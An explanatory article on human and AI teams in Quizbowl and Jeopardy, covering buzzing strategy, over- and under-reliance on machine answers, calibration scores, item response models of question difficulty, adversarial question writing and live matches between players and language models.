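# Human and AI teams on trivia questions: when to trust a machine's answer

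## How quiz games measure trust in a machine's answer

Human–AI question answering is the study of what people do when a computer offers an answer to a question they are also trying to answer. If the two answers differ, the person has to decide which one to give. A physician who disagrees with a diagnostic program faces the same choice but may not learn for months who was right, whereas trivia players find out at once. Researchers have therefore used quiz competitions to measure how well people make this decision, especially Quizbowl, a team game that tens of thousands of school and college students play in organised tournaments. Much of this work comes from Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and former Quizbowl player, and his students and colleagues.

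### The rules of Quizbowl

Two teams compete to answer a question, called a tossup, that a moderator reads aloud. Any player may press a buzzer at any point, which stops the reading, and must then answer immediately without consulting anyone. A player who buzzes therefore commits to an answer, often with only partial information.

The timing of a buzz is informative because the clues run from hard to easy. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) includes a tossup on Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Its first sentence describes the librettist, who at the premiere played a character asking for a glass of wine, which few players know. The last sentence asks for a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument, which almost anyone with a passing knowledge of opera can answer. A player who buzzes early therefore knows more than one who needs the final clue. If a question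 on Paris opened with "this capital of France", an example from *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), it would reward whoever pressed the buzzer fastest.

A correct answer to a tossup earns 10 points. A wrong answer costs 5 points if the player interrupted the reading, and it shuts the player's team out of the question, so the opponents can hear the rest without competing to answer first. The team that answers the tossup correctly then receives a bonus, a question in three parts on a common theme, with 10 points for each part. Teammates confer before they answer the bonus. A team can thus earn up to 40 points from one tossup and its bonus.

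### When to buzz

The points imply a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the player's current answer is right. Buzzing gains 10 points with probability p and loses 5 points with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

This is positive when p is greater than 1/3, so a player who would otherwise say nothing and score nothing should buzz as soon as their answer has a better than one-in-three chance of being right.

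Real games are harder because silence is seldom worth exactly zero, and the confidence a player needs before buzzing depends on the opponents. Suppose the opponents are certain to answer correctly if they hear the whole question. A wrong buzz then loses 15 points relative to them: the 5-point penalty plus the 10 points they collect. If waiting would give each side an even chance of answering first, silence is worth zero on average, and the player should buzz only when 10p − 15(1 − p) exceeds 0, which requires p above 0.6. But if an opponent is about to buzz correctly on the next word, silence loses 10 points, and any p above 0.2 is enough.

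The bonus lowers the threshold. If a team averages 15 points on its bonuses, winning the tossup is worth 25 points instead of 10, and the simple rule, again ignoring opponents, gives a threshold of 1/6. At the end of the question, the interruption penalty no longer applies, so a wrong guess loses no points.

Human players seem fairly cautious. Rodriguez and colleagues collected 3.9 million records from a website where people practise Quizbowl, and found that the average player buzzed after about 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time. The 60% accuracy is an average over all buzzes, easy and hard, so it does not show the lowest confidence at which people would buzz.

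A machine also needs a rule for when to buzz. Rodriguez and colleagues split their system into a guesser, which proposes an answer after each word, and a buzzer, which estimates the probability that the current guess is right and interrupts when it passes 0.5. They left opponents out of the calculation. They also tested a simpler rule, a fixed cut-off on the guesser's own confidence score. They estimated that a machine using this rule had about a 1% chance of beating an average human to the correct answer, compared with 30% for the best trained buzzer and 50% for a perfect one, all with the same guesser. The guesser's confidence scores were too high, so the fixed cut-off made the machine interrupt before it had the right answer.

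### From opponents to teammates

Computers first played these games against people. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Contestants on that show may buzz only once the host has finished reading, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this favoured Watson, which received an electronic signal at that moment while the two men had to watch for a light. Boyd-Graber's group built a system called QANTA (short for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity") for Quizbowl, where a machine must also judge when it has heard enough of the question to answer. QANTA tied its first exhibition match in 2015 and beat Jennings that autumn. QANTA lost 145 to 345 to a strong human team in 2016 and won 260 to 215 a year later. In May 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions came to Maryland and beat a machine 190 to 160. One of them, Roger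 Craig, told Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, that his side would probably have won about 60% of any rematches. The score somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, since undergraduates had entered the machine and the organisers' QANTA website describes it as less powerful than their other systems. Boyd-Graber now considers computers more accurate than even good human players, and his group has moved on to matches in which people and computers play on the same team.

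### Trust, reliance and the moment of decision

When the machine is a teammate, trust has to be distinguished from reliance, although everyday speech treats them as the same. Trust is what a person believes or feels about the machine, and reliance is what the person does with its answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. One customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, while another may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

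Researchers can observe reliance directly, but to measure trust they have to ask, usually by having people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. A quiz game records reliance, and researchers have to be careful when inferring trust from it, because a player with no idea of the answer may take the machine's suggestion without trusting the machine much.

Reliance also comes in two forms. In delegation, the person decides whether to let the machine act before seeing its answer. In adoption, the person sees the machine's answer and then decides whether to use it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) included both in the two tournaments they held in 2025. On tossups, an AI teammate could buzz by itself unless its human teammates had muted it beforehand. On bonuses, the humans first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two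 AI teammates before choosing a final one. A muted AI still made suggestions on bonuses, so a team could reject its buzz timing and still use its knowledge.

To delegate well, a team needs a good sense of how accurate the machine is over many questions. When deciding whether to adopt a particular answer, the team has to weigh that answer, and any confidence score or explanation given with it, against its own.

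### Four cases and two kinds of mistake

Adoption is the easier of the two to score, as long as the person answers first. Otherwise, when a player gives the machine's correct answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed the player's answer or only matched it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask each participant for an initial decision, show the advice, and ask again. Each question has four possible starting positions.

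| Player's first answer | Machine's answer | Player keeps the first answer | Player takes the machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right either way | Right either way |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong either way | Wrong either way |

Only the middle two rows test the player's judgment of the machine. Schemmer and colleagues leave the other two out. If both are wrong and the player nonetheless ends up with the right answer, they regard that as collaboration, a good thing but a different one. Each middle row then yields an error rate with its own denominator:

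Over-reliance = (player right at first, machine wrong, player gives up the right answer) ÷ (all questions with player right at first and machine wrong)

Under-reliance = (player wrong at first, machine right, player stays wrong) ÷ (all questions with player wrong at first and machine right)

Schemmer and colleagues report success rates instead of error rates. Their "relative self-reliance" is 1 minus the first rate, and their "relative AI reliance" is 1 minus the second. An ideal player would score 1 on both.

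Their own experiment shows why two numbers are better than one. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the machine was wrong on half of them. In the group that received plain advice, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. People had sometimes followed the machine, but the resulting gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They gave up a correct answer in about 28% of the cases where the machine was wrong, and failed to switch to a correct one in about 70% of the cases where the machine could have corrected them.

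Gor and colleagues adapt these rates to teams with two AI advisers. They count under-reliance when the team starts out wrong, the right answer appears somewhere in at least one machine's output (including its explanation), and the team does not switch. They count over-reliance when the team starts out right, at least one machine is wrong, and the team switches. Under the second definition, the other machine's output may support the team's correct answer, which makes that answer much easier to keep than it was for Schemmer's participants, whose only adviser contradicted them. A team that drops its own wrong answer for one machine's wrong answer, while the other machine has the right one, does not count as under-relying, because it switched. Low rates in the tournaments are therefore not directly comparable with high rates in the hotel-review study. The printed denominators for the two rates,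 998 and 666, also add up to 1,664, although Gor and colleagues report only 1,440 bonus decisions.

Researchers also haven't settled on shared terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, distinguishes three main schemes. When a person who is wrong sees correct advice and follows it, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Below, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" always refer to mistakes.

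### Confidence as a number

The reliance rates show how often people chose badly. To choose well, they need to know how likely each answer is to be right. Stated confidence is a good guide to this only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* uses the standard example of a weather forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70% of them. Likewise, a quiz player who claims to be 70% sure of many answers should be right on 70% of them.

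The Brier score is a common way to score confidence. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the difference between that number and the stated probability is squared. The score is the average of these squares over many questions, and lower is better.

Carroll describes a case in which a person and a machine both wrongly name Persepolis as the capital of Persia under the ruler who defeated the Median Empire. The person is 25% sure and the machine 75% sure. The person's penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the machine's is 0.75² = 0.5625, nine times as much. An ordinary quiz would score the two answers alike, but the machine's is far more dangerous for a teammate deciding whether to listen. Boyd-Graber's group has reported this kind of overconfidence in machines.

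Because the error is squared, players cannot improve their expected score by overstating or understating their confidence. If a player's true chance of being right is p and the player states f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

Well-calibrated confidence is not always useful. A player who is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but teammates can't tell which answers to doubt. If the player gave the same answers but reported 95% confidence in the right ones and 5% in the wrong ones, the Brier score would fall to 0.0025 and teammates could tell which answers to trust.

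### Whose answer to give

Suppose a player is right on 60% of questions and a machine on 75%. Their errors are independent, so a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and when both are wrong they give different answers. The first column of figures below shows the results for 100 ordinary questions. The second shows the results for 100 questions on which the player is 90% sure before seeing the machine's answer. The player is well calibrated, and so is right on 90% of these questions, while the machine is still right on 75%.

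| Invented example, per 100 questions | Player right 60% of the time | Player right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 67.5 |
| Only the machine right | 30 | 7.5 |
| Only the player right | 15 | 22.5 |
| Neither right | 10 | 2.5 |
| Disagreements in total | 55 | 32.5 |
| Machine right, as a share of disagreements | 55% | 23% |
| Player right, as a share of disagreements | 27% | 69% |

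On ordinary questions, a player with no other information should side with the machine when the two disagree. The machine is right in only about 55% of disagreements, compared with 75% of all questions, because disagreements exclude the questions both got right. Always taking the machine's answer would give 75 correct answers in 100. A team that picked the right answer whenever either the player or the machine had it would get 90, so judging well when to trust the machine could add up to 15 correct answers.

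On the questions in the second column, the advice reverses because the human's answer is three times as likely to be right as the machine's, even though the machine is still more accurate on average. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whose answer to trust on a particular question.

If the player's answer has probability p of being right and the machine's has probability m, the player should keep their own answer when p(1 − m) is greater than m(1 − p), which simplifies to p greater than m. Both numbers are hard to estimate. The player's 90% confidence has to match their accuracy. If they are right only 70% of the time at that level of confidence, the machine's answer, at 75%, is more likely to be right. The machine's 75% is an average over all sorts of questions, but the player needs to know its accuracy on questions like the current one. The questions on which a good player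 feels sure may well be easy for the machine too, and if it is right on 95% of those, the player should take its answer even when their 90% is accurate.

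## Which questions people answer better and which machines answer better

A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on any one question, so a player needs to know which kinds of question favour people and which favour machines. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé III and colleagues (2024) looked for these kinds by comparing more than 300,000 responses from 155 experienced players and about 70 AI systems. The questions came from Protobowl, a Quizbowl practice website. The researchers made several test items from each question, the first with only the opening clue, the second with the first two clues, and so on, for a total of 3,042 items. The AI systems included language models of many sizes, up to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and search programs, most of which earned credit if the Wikipedia pages they retrieved contained the answer.

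### From one skill to several

The researchers analysed the responses with item response theory, which designers of standardised tests use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the simplest version, each player or machine i has a skill sᵢ and each question j has a difficulty dⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(sᵢ − dⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

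The function σ turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct answer is 50% if skill equals difficulty, about 73% if skill is one unit higher, and about 27% if skill is one unit lower. Nobody observes skill or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

A single scale puts everyone in the same order on every question. If the machine has more skill than the player, the formula gives the machine the better chance whether the question is about opera or chemistry. The usual remedy is to give each player or machine several skills, and to give each question a set of weights αⱼ for how much each skill matters:

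P(correct) = σ(sᵢ · αⱼ − dⱼ),

where the dot means multiplying each skill by its weight and adding the results. This version has problems of its own. Quite different combinations of skills and weights can predict the same answers, which makes the skills hard to interpret. It also treats questions as numbered items with no content, so it has nothing to offer on a question that nobody has answered yet.

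Gor and colleagues call their version CAIMIRA, pronounced "chimera". Each question has a separate difficulty dⱼₖ on every dimension k, and a relevance rⱼₖ, which is the share of the question that depends on that dimension. The relevances of a question add up to 1. The formula becomes

P(correct) = σ( Σₖ rⱼₖ (sᵢₖ − dⱼₖ) ).

On each dimension, CAIMIRA subtracts the difficulty from the skill and multiplies by the relevance, then adds up the results. The researchers set the average difficulty on each dimension to zero because otherwise adding the same amount to every skill and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. They computed relevance and difficulty from the text of the question, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, so CAIMIRA can make predictions about new questions. Adding a new machine, however, requires fitting the model again.

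An invented example with two dimensions, interpreting indirect clues and recalling history, shows how the favourite can change. The player has a skill of 1.5 on indirect clues and 0 on history, while the machine has −0.5 and 2.5, so the machine is more skilled on average. A question has a difficulty of 0.5 on both dimensions and depends 80% on indirect clues and 20% on history.

- Player: 0.8 × (1.5 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.7, a 67% chance of being right.
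- Machine: 0.8 × (−0.5 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (2.5 − 0.5) = −0.4, a 40% chance of being right.

On a question that depends 20% on indirect clues and 80% on history, the same calculation gives the player a 45% chance of answering correctly and the machine an 80% chance. A model that used a single skill score for each of them would have given the machine the better chance on both questions.

### The five dimensions

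The researchers used five dimensions because adding more barely improved the predictions. The fitting procedure doesn't name the dimensions, so they chose names based on the topics and features of wording that went with high relevance on each one.

| Dimension | Typical questions | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect descriptions, often of fictional characters and events | People |
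| History and events | Links between people, places and events | Large language models |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from the sciences | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Who wrote, composed or led what | Most players and systems, since the questions are fairly easy |
| Complex semantics | Popular events described in long sentences with uncommon terms | Search programs and models with a large store of facts |

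Abduction means reasoning from clues to the explanation that best fits them. One of the hardest items of this type has the single clue "Homer claimed that this place never has storms and is bound in aether," and the answer is Mount Olympus. Homer's name doesn't narrow the search much, so a player has to work out that a place with no bad weather might be the home of the gods. By contrast, a clue from the history dimension is "This man was killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging the castle Charlus-Chabrol". The castle's name is enough to identify the siege and therefore the man, Richard I of England. A machine that has stored the fact can answer at once, while most people have never heard of the castle.

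Gor and colleagues also sorted the questions into twelve groups by their pattern of difficulty. The table shows accuracy on the hardest abductive question group, on a group about geography and politics in which the history dimension dominates, and on all questions. The groups of 15 players are artificial, made by pooling the answers of separate players.

| Accuracy (%) | Single players | Groups of 15 players | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
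|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest abductive items | 76.2 | 85.2 | 49.5 | 76.2 |
| Geography and politics | 85.0 | 89.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| All items | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

Single players beat GPT-4 Turbo in only one of the twelve question groups, the hardest abductive items, where they led by almost 27 points. GPT-4 Turbo did better in the other eleven, including a hard "mixed bag" on which Gor and colleagues describe AI systems as struggling. It scored 90.9% there, and single players scored 74.9%. GPT-4o matched single players even on the hardest abductive items, so the human advantage had already narrowed by the time the study came out.

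The name "abductive recall" also fits some of these items only loosely. The hardest group includes a clue about *A Wrinkle in Time* that names three of its characters and one about the medians of a triangle that names the theorem for calculating their length. Most items in the group have only one clue, so they may be hard partly because they give little information.

### How far to trust the comparison

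Most Protobowl players had answered only a few dozen of the questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. The researchers therefore combined players of similar skill into artificial players of 5, 10 or 15 people, and kept some individuals separate. If several members of a group had answered a question, the majority decided the group's answer. There were five groups of each size and five individuals, which accounts for all 155 people (5 × (1 + 5 + 10 + 15)). The results for "single players" therefore come from only five people. The groups are also a poor guide to real teams, whose members can talk to each other and combine half-remembered facts.

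The researchers then filled in answers that players never gave. They assumed that a player who answered correctly after the third clue would also have been right after the fourth and fifth, and that a player who answered wrongly after the third would also have been wrong after the first and second. This is reasonable if clues always get easier, but a player who waits for the fourth clue and then answers correctly leaves no record of having been stumped by the first. The language models had to answer every item, while people mostly answered when they thought they knew. This difference probably makes people look better on the hardest opening clues, where they outperformed the models, although carrying wrong answers back to earlier clues has the opposite effect.

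Gor and colleagues caution that the machines' near-perfect scores may partly reflect models having seen the questions before. The questions had been public since 2011, and the companies that build the largest models do not fully disclose their training data. We can't tell from the data how much of GPT-4o's 99.3% score on geography and politics comes from having memorised the questions.

The general pattern does appear elsewhere, however. Roger Craig, one of the *Jeopardy!* champions who beat the Maryland system in 2019, told Carroll that it sometimes had trouble with "squishy" questions that required lateral thinking. The system was at least as fast and accurate as the champions on plain facts, such as a pop star's birth date or the melting point of an element. In *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which used newly written questions, language models did well at retrieving facts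 from unambiguous clues and badly on abstract descriptions.

### Writing questions that mislead machines

Sung and colleagues wanted adversarial questions, which mislead AI systems but remain clear and answerable for people. They hired six experienced question writers and ten editors, who used an interface connected to GPT-3.5. After each sentence, the interface showed the model's current guess, its confidence, and whether it would have buzzed. If the model found the answer too early, the writer changed the clue and tried again. Writers were told to keep the model's guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and that confident wrong guesses were welcome.

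The answer to one question was "three". An early draft included the clue "This number of characters appear in the name of a Chinese classic", and the model answered correctly. An editor revised the opening of the question so that the model answered incorrectly but people could still answer it.

The writer, a subject editor and a head editor checked that every clue was accurate and pointed to a single answer, because a vague or false question can easily defeat a machine without revealing anything about it. The clues also had to become easier for people, so that most players could answer by the end. The finished set had 243 questions with 1,236 sentences of clues. The researchers used it in live matches, which gave them another check that people could answer the questions.

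Boyd-Graber also has his students write adversarial questions. Some ask for information too recent to be in the training data, such as the title of a book published last week. Others leave out a step that requires common sense to fill in, or require the machine to combine separate parts of the question. Questions about recent events exploit only missing information, so access to a search engine could remove much of the difficulty without any improvement in reasoning.

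Adversarial questions go out of date as models improve. Sung and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the questions from *Trick Me If You Can*, which writers had developed against the much weaker systems of 2018. GPT-4 answered 80% of these questions correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues. Models found the newer questions much harder and were two to four times as accurate on the old set. Even so, the models were more accurate overall than the people who played against them.

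### What the 2025 tournaments showed

The 2025 tournaments also used adversarial questions. Many rounds had themes that the organisers expected to be hard for machines, such as wordplay, cultural references and reasoning about time. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues compared the average accuracy of people and machines on each bonus question and sorted the questions into four categories.

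| Category | Rule | Share of bonus questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | Machines more accurate by over 20 points | 45% |
| Balanced | All remaining questions | 26% |
| Hard for both | Both below 40% accuracy | 18% |
| Harder for AI | People more accurate by over 20 points | 11% |

Machines thus had a clear advantage on four times as many questions as people did, even though the writers were targeting machines' weaknesses. The machines were not exceptionally strong. Entrants in an open competition had built them from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the machines' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. They did well on literature and military history but had more trouble with music, spatial reasoning and questions that linked different fields. Their success with literature contrasts with the CAIMIRA study, where the indirect questions that favoured people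 often described fictional characters and plots.

The percentages are uncertain because they rest on few human answers per question. The tournaments produced 1,440 human answers to 420 bonus parts, or about 3.4 per part. With three answers, one team's result changes human accuracy by 33 points, which is more than the 20-point cut-off. Some questions probably landed in a category by chance, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of four to one.

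A better measure of what people can add is how often they know something that the machines don't. If people and machines fail on different questions, a team can beat both, which is called complementarity. In the tournaments, people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and at least one of a team's two machines was right 77.6% of the time. Either the people or at least one machine had the right answer in 81.2% of cases, so people alone were right in just 3.6%.

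People were right when both machines were wrong in 3.6% of all cases. Both machines were wrong in 22.4% of cases, and people were right 42.8% of the time overall, so the figure would have been 9.6% (0.428 × 0.224) if people and machines had made their mistakes independently. When both machines were wrong, people were right only about 16% of the time (3.6 ÷ 22.4). The questions that both machines got wrong were usually hard for people too. The two machines complemented each other much more: at least one was right in 77.6% of cases, while choosing one of their answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams could therefore gain far more by picking the better machine answer than by supplying their own.

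### How much room is left

Carroll reports a similar overall gap on a recent set of Quizbowl questions from a study by Boyd-Graber's group, whose system answered 70% correctly while people answered about 55% correctly. If their errors were independent, people would be right and the system wrong on about 16.5% of such questions (0.55 × 0.30). The overlap in the tournaments suggests the true figure is lower. Carroll adds that machines are catching up on adversarial questions as well.

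A machine can do worse on some kinds of questions than on others and still outscore people on them. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, collected 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. GPT-4o was right on 96.6% of questions whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% of those whose answer had no entry at all. People did about equally well on both, at 41.9% and 40.5%. GPT-4o also did somewhat worse when the answer was a number, as in "How many of the 50 U.S. states have a coastline?", which requires checking many facts and counting.

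GPT-4o was still far more accurate than the people in both of its weak areas. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 41.6% for the people. But GPT-4o received each question in full, while the app's players, whose skill is unknown, could answer before seeing the whole question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 44.2% when it received only the first quarter of each question.

Some individual questions are exceptions. One asked for a portable camping light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". While 67% of the people who tried it correctly answered "lantern", GPT-4o often answered "torch". A player would have good reason to overrule GPT-4o, since the question's wording rules out "torch".

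People have fewer such advantages over more recent models on ordinary trivia. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 96% of 300 older *Jeopardy!* clues and 95% of 300 clues from 2025 onward. They present the second result as evidence that the model doesn't depend on having seen the clues. However, they chose 2025 as the starting point because it came after Qwen2.5, a smaller and older model in the same study, was trained, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have seen some of the later clues in training.

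The smaller model, a version of Qwen2.5 that fits in a 9-gigabyte file, was right on 88% of science clues and 87% of clues about places, but only 58% of wordplay clues and 48% of the clues in Final Jeopardy, the show's closing round. The clues' dollar values, which reflect how hard the show's writers expect them to be for people, made little difference, with 71% accuracy on the easy clues and 64% on the hard ones. Wordplay can require working with the letters and sounds of words, which Noever and McKee consider a remaining weakness of language models. It is unclear from Claude Opus 4.8's overall score of 95% whether it shares this weakness.

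None of these studies tests a 2026 model and experienced players on the same adversarial questions, so it is unknown how much people and current machines could add to each other's performance on hard questions. On ordinary trivia, the gain must be small. If a machine answers 95 questions in 100 correctly, a person can correct at most five. If people knew the answer to 16% of those, as they did in the tournaments when both machines failed, even a team that always chose correctly between the person's and the machine's answers would gain less than one question in 100.

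## Who knows when they are right: players against language models in live matches

When a machine and its human teammates disagree, the machine's confidence can help them choose, but only if the machine is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Sung and colleagues tested this by having language models compete against experienced Quizbowl teams on the adversarial questions in GRACE. Their three competitions included 17 human teams and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mistral AI's much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Of the 93 matches, 55 were between a human team and a model, and 38 between two human teams.

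### How a model's confidence became a buzz

Before the matches, the researchers worked out when the models would buzz. They cut each question into pieces averaging 13 words. They gave the model the first piece, then the first two, and so on, and asked for its best guess each time. The prompt also included similar past questions and their answers as examples.

The confidence came from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. The researchers added the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent, and had the model buzz once the sum rose above −0.03 for the GPT models or −0.05 for Mistral. GPT-4 and GPT-4o therefore buzzed only when they gave their answer a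 probability above about 97% (e^−0.03). If an answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the product would be 0.96, and GPT-4 would have waited for another clue.

The researchers chose these thresholds using an earlier event in which expert players competed against ChatGPT. They wanted to give a model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player. In the new matches, a buzzer sounded when the moderator reached the point worked out in advance.

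A threshold of 97% is very cautious for a game in which buzzing can be worthwhile with a one-in-three chance of being right. If the token probabilities had been calibrated, the GPT models would have been wrong on at most about 3% of their buzzes.

The answer to one question was Van Gogh's self-portraits. The question's first sentence mentioned an artist who used genetic samples from a man's relative to clone one of the man's features. The second described a picture with a Japanese print, *Geishas in a Landscape*, on the wall. GPT-4o buzzed right after the print's title, answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team buzzed in the last sentence, after the words "a Dutch artist", and earned 10 points.

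Sung and colleagues use this question to illustrate that the humans were better calibrated. The late human buzz is weak evidence of that, because once GPT-4o was out, the humans could wait without risk of losing the question to it. GPT-4o's buzz is stronger evidence that it was overconfident, because it had given a wrong answer a probability of at least 97% with most of the clues still to come.

### What the buzzes showed

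The researchers divided the human teams into quartiles by their number of correct buzzes and compared how often each group buzzed per match. At its peak, the top quartile's rate of correct buzzes was more than twice the best model's. GPT-4 had fewer correct buzzes than half the human teams for most of the question. Both GPT models also buzzed wrongly much more often than people did, most of all early on, and especially GPT-4.

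The models' early guesses warranted little confidence. GPT-4o's best guess was right only 8.6% of the time after the first fifth of the clues, 32% after three-fifths, and 54% after all of them.

Buzz counts depend on both how much a player knows and how well the player judges that knowledge. To separate the two, the researchers asked 15 players to answer 35 to 40 questions outside the matches, giving a best guess after every clue and noting whether they would have buzzed. For most of the question, the best models' guesses were more accurate than those of the bottom three-quarters of players. But people were better at choosing when to buzz. When their current guess was right, people buzzed more than half the time for most of the question, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. When the guess was wrong, people were usually less likely than the models to buzz.

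The models' token probabilities did not separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the players' judgment did, so a different threshold could not have solved both of the models' problems. Lowering it would have made them buzz more often whether they were right or wrong, and raising it would have made them buzz less often in either case.

The evidence supports the claim that experienced players were better than these models at deciding when to commit to an answer. Sung and colleagues go further and conclude that people were "better calibrated", but calibration is not quite the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. It requires confidence to match accuracy, and the players never stated a probability. We can't tell how confident they were from the buzzes, because a player who is 95% sure and one who is 50% sure may both buzz.

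The writers also put the models at a disadvantage by designing the questions to mislead GPT-3.5, while nobody tried to make the human players overconfident in the same way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which come from the same company, may share some of GPT-3.5's mistakes, so the gap between people and models could be smaller on ordinary questions.

The results are less clear for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Sung and colleagues report that in every subject category, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes than people, while GPT-4 had a worse one. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that GPT-4o buzzed wrongly much more often than people, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

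The players noticed the models' poor judgment. Several called GPT-4 "too aggressive", while Mistral often buzzed late. A question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about another author, Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", and human players gave the right answer. Models made stranger mistakes on a question about *Philosophical Investigations*, a work of philosophy, guessing "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No human player gave an answer so far from the subject. A teammate could easily reject a children's novel as an answer about philosophy, but "Zora Neale Hurston" is plausible enough to mislead someone who doesn't know the answer.

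### The CALSCORE metric

Sung and colleagues also proposed a score, CALSCORE, that counts a model's confident mistakes more heavily when people do not yet know the answer. For each clue t, let gₜ be +1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let cₜ be the model's confidence between 0 and 1, and let hₜ be the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. For one question,

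CALSCORE = 1 − r( average over clues of (1 − hₜ) gₜ cₜ ).

The function r converts the average, which lies between −1 and 1, to a number between 0 and 1:

r(x) = (σ(x) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)),

where σ is the same function that CAIMIRA uses to turn skill into a probability. CALSCORE measures error, so lower is better. The following example has three clues.

| Clue | Model's guess | gₜ | cₜ | hₜ | (1 − hₜ) gₜ cₜ |
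|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.800 |
| 2 | Right | +1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.450 |
| 3 | Right | +1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

The last column averages −0.042. Applying r to this average gives 0.48, and CALSCORE is 0.52. Without the human weights, the average would be 0.23 and CALSCORE would be 0.37. The weights increase the error because the model guessed wrong when no team had answered, while its most confident right guess came after three-quarters of the teams had answered.

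Sung and colleagues found that the human weights raised the error of all six models they scored this way, and concluded that the weights reveal errors that other measures miss. But the weights can also raise the measured error of a model that makes no mistakes. If the model in the example had been right and 100% confident on every clue, its error would be 0 without the weights and 0.15 with them, only because some human teams also knew the answer.

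The definition of hₜ is also inconsistent. It is the share of teams that have answered correctly so far in one place, as in the example, and the share of buzzes so far that were correct in another. If one team out of 17 has buzzed, and was right, hₜ is about 0.06 under the first definition and 1 under the second. A value of 1 would give the model's guess no weight.

More seriously, a model can improve its CALSCORE by overstating its confidence. To simplify, we can ignore the human weights and the function r, and assume a model is right 60% of the time.

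- If it always claims 100% confidence, its average score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20.
- If it truthfully claims 60%, its average score is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Higher is better here, so the overconfident model scores better. Adding r back does not change the order. On a single clue that no team has answered, the expected CALSCORE is 0.40 for the overconfident model and 0.44 for the truthful one. More generally, a model that is right with probability p and claims confidence c averages c(2p − 1), which is highest at c = 1 when p is above one-half and at c = 0 when p is below it. Statisticians call a score "proper" if honest probabilities give the best expected result. The Brier score is proper, and under it the truthful model does better, with a penalty of 0.24 against 0.40.

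CALSCORE therefore mixes accuracy with confidence and cannot show by itself that a model is poorly calibrated. Sung and colleagues use it to rank the six models overall and to identify the questions with the worst calibration. These included questions with several plausible answers, such as one on fish as a Buddhist symbol, and questions that described works without naming them. The findings about early buzzes, wrong buzzes and the top quartile of teams come from the buzz records and do not depend on CALSCORE.

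### Token probabilities and stated confidence

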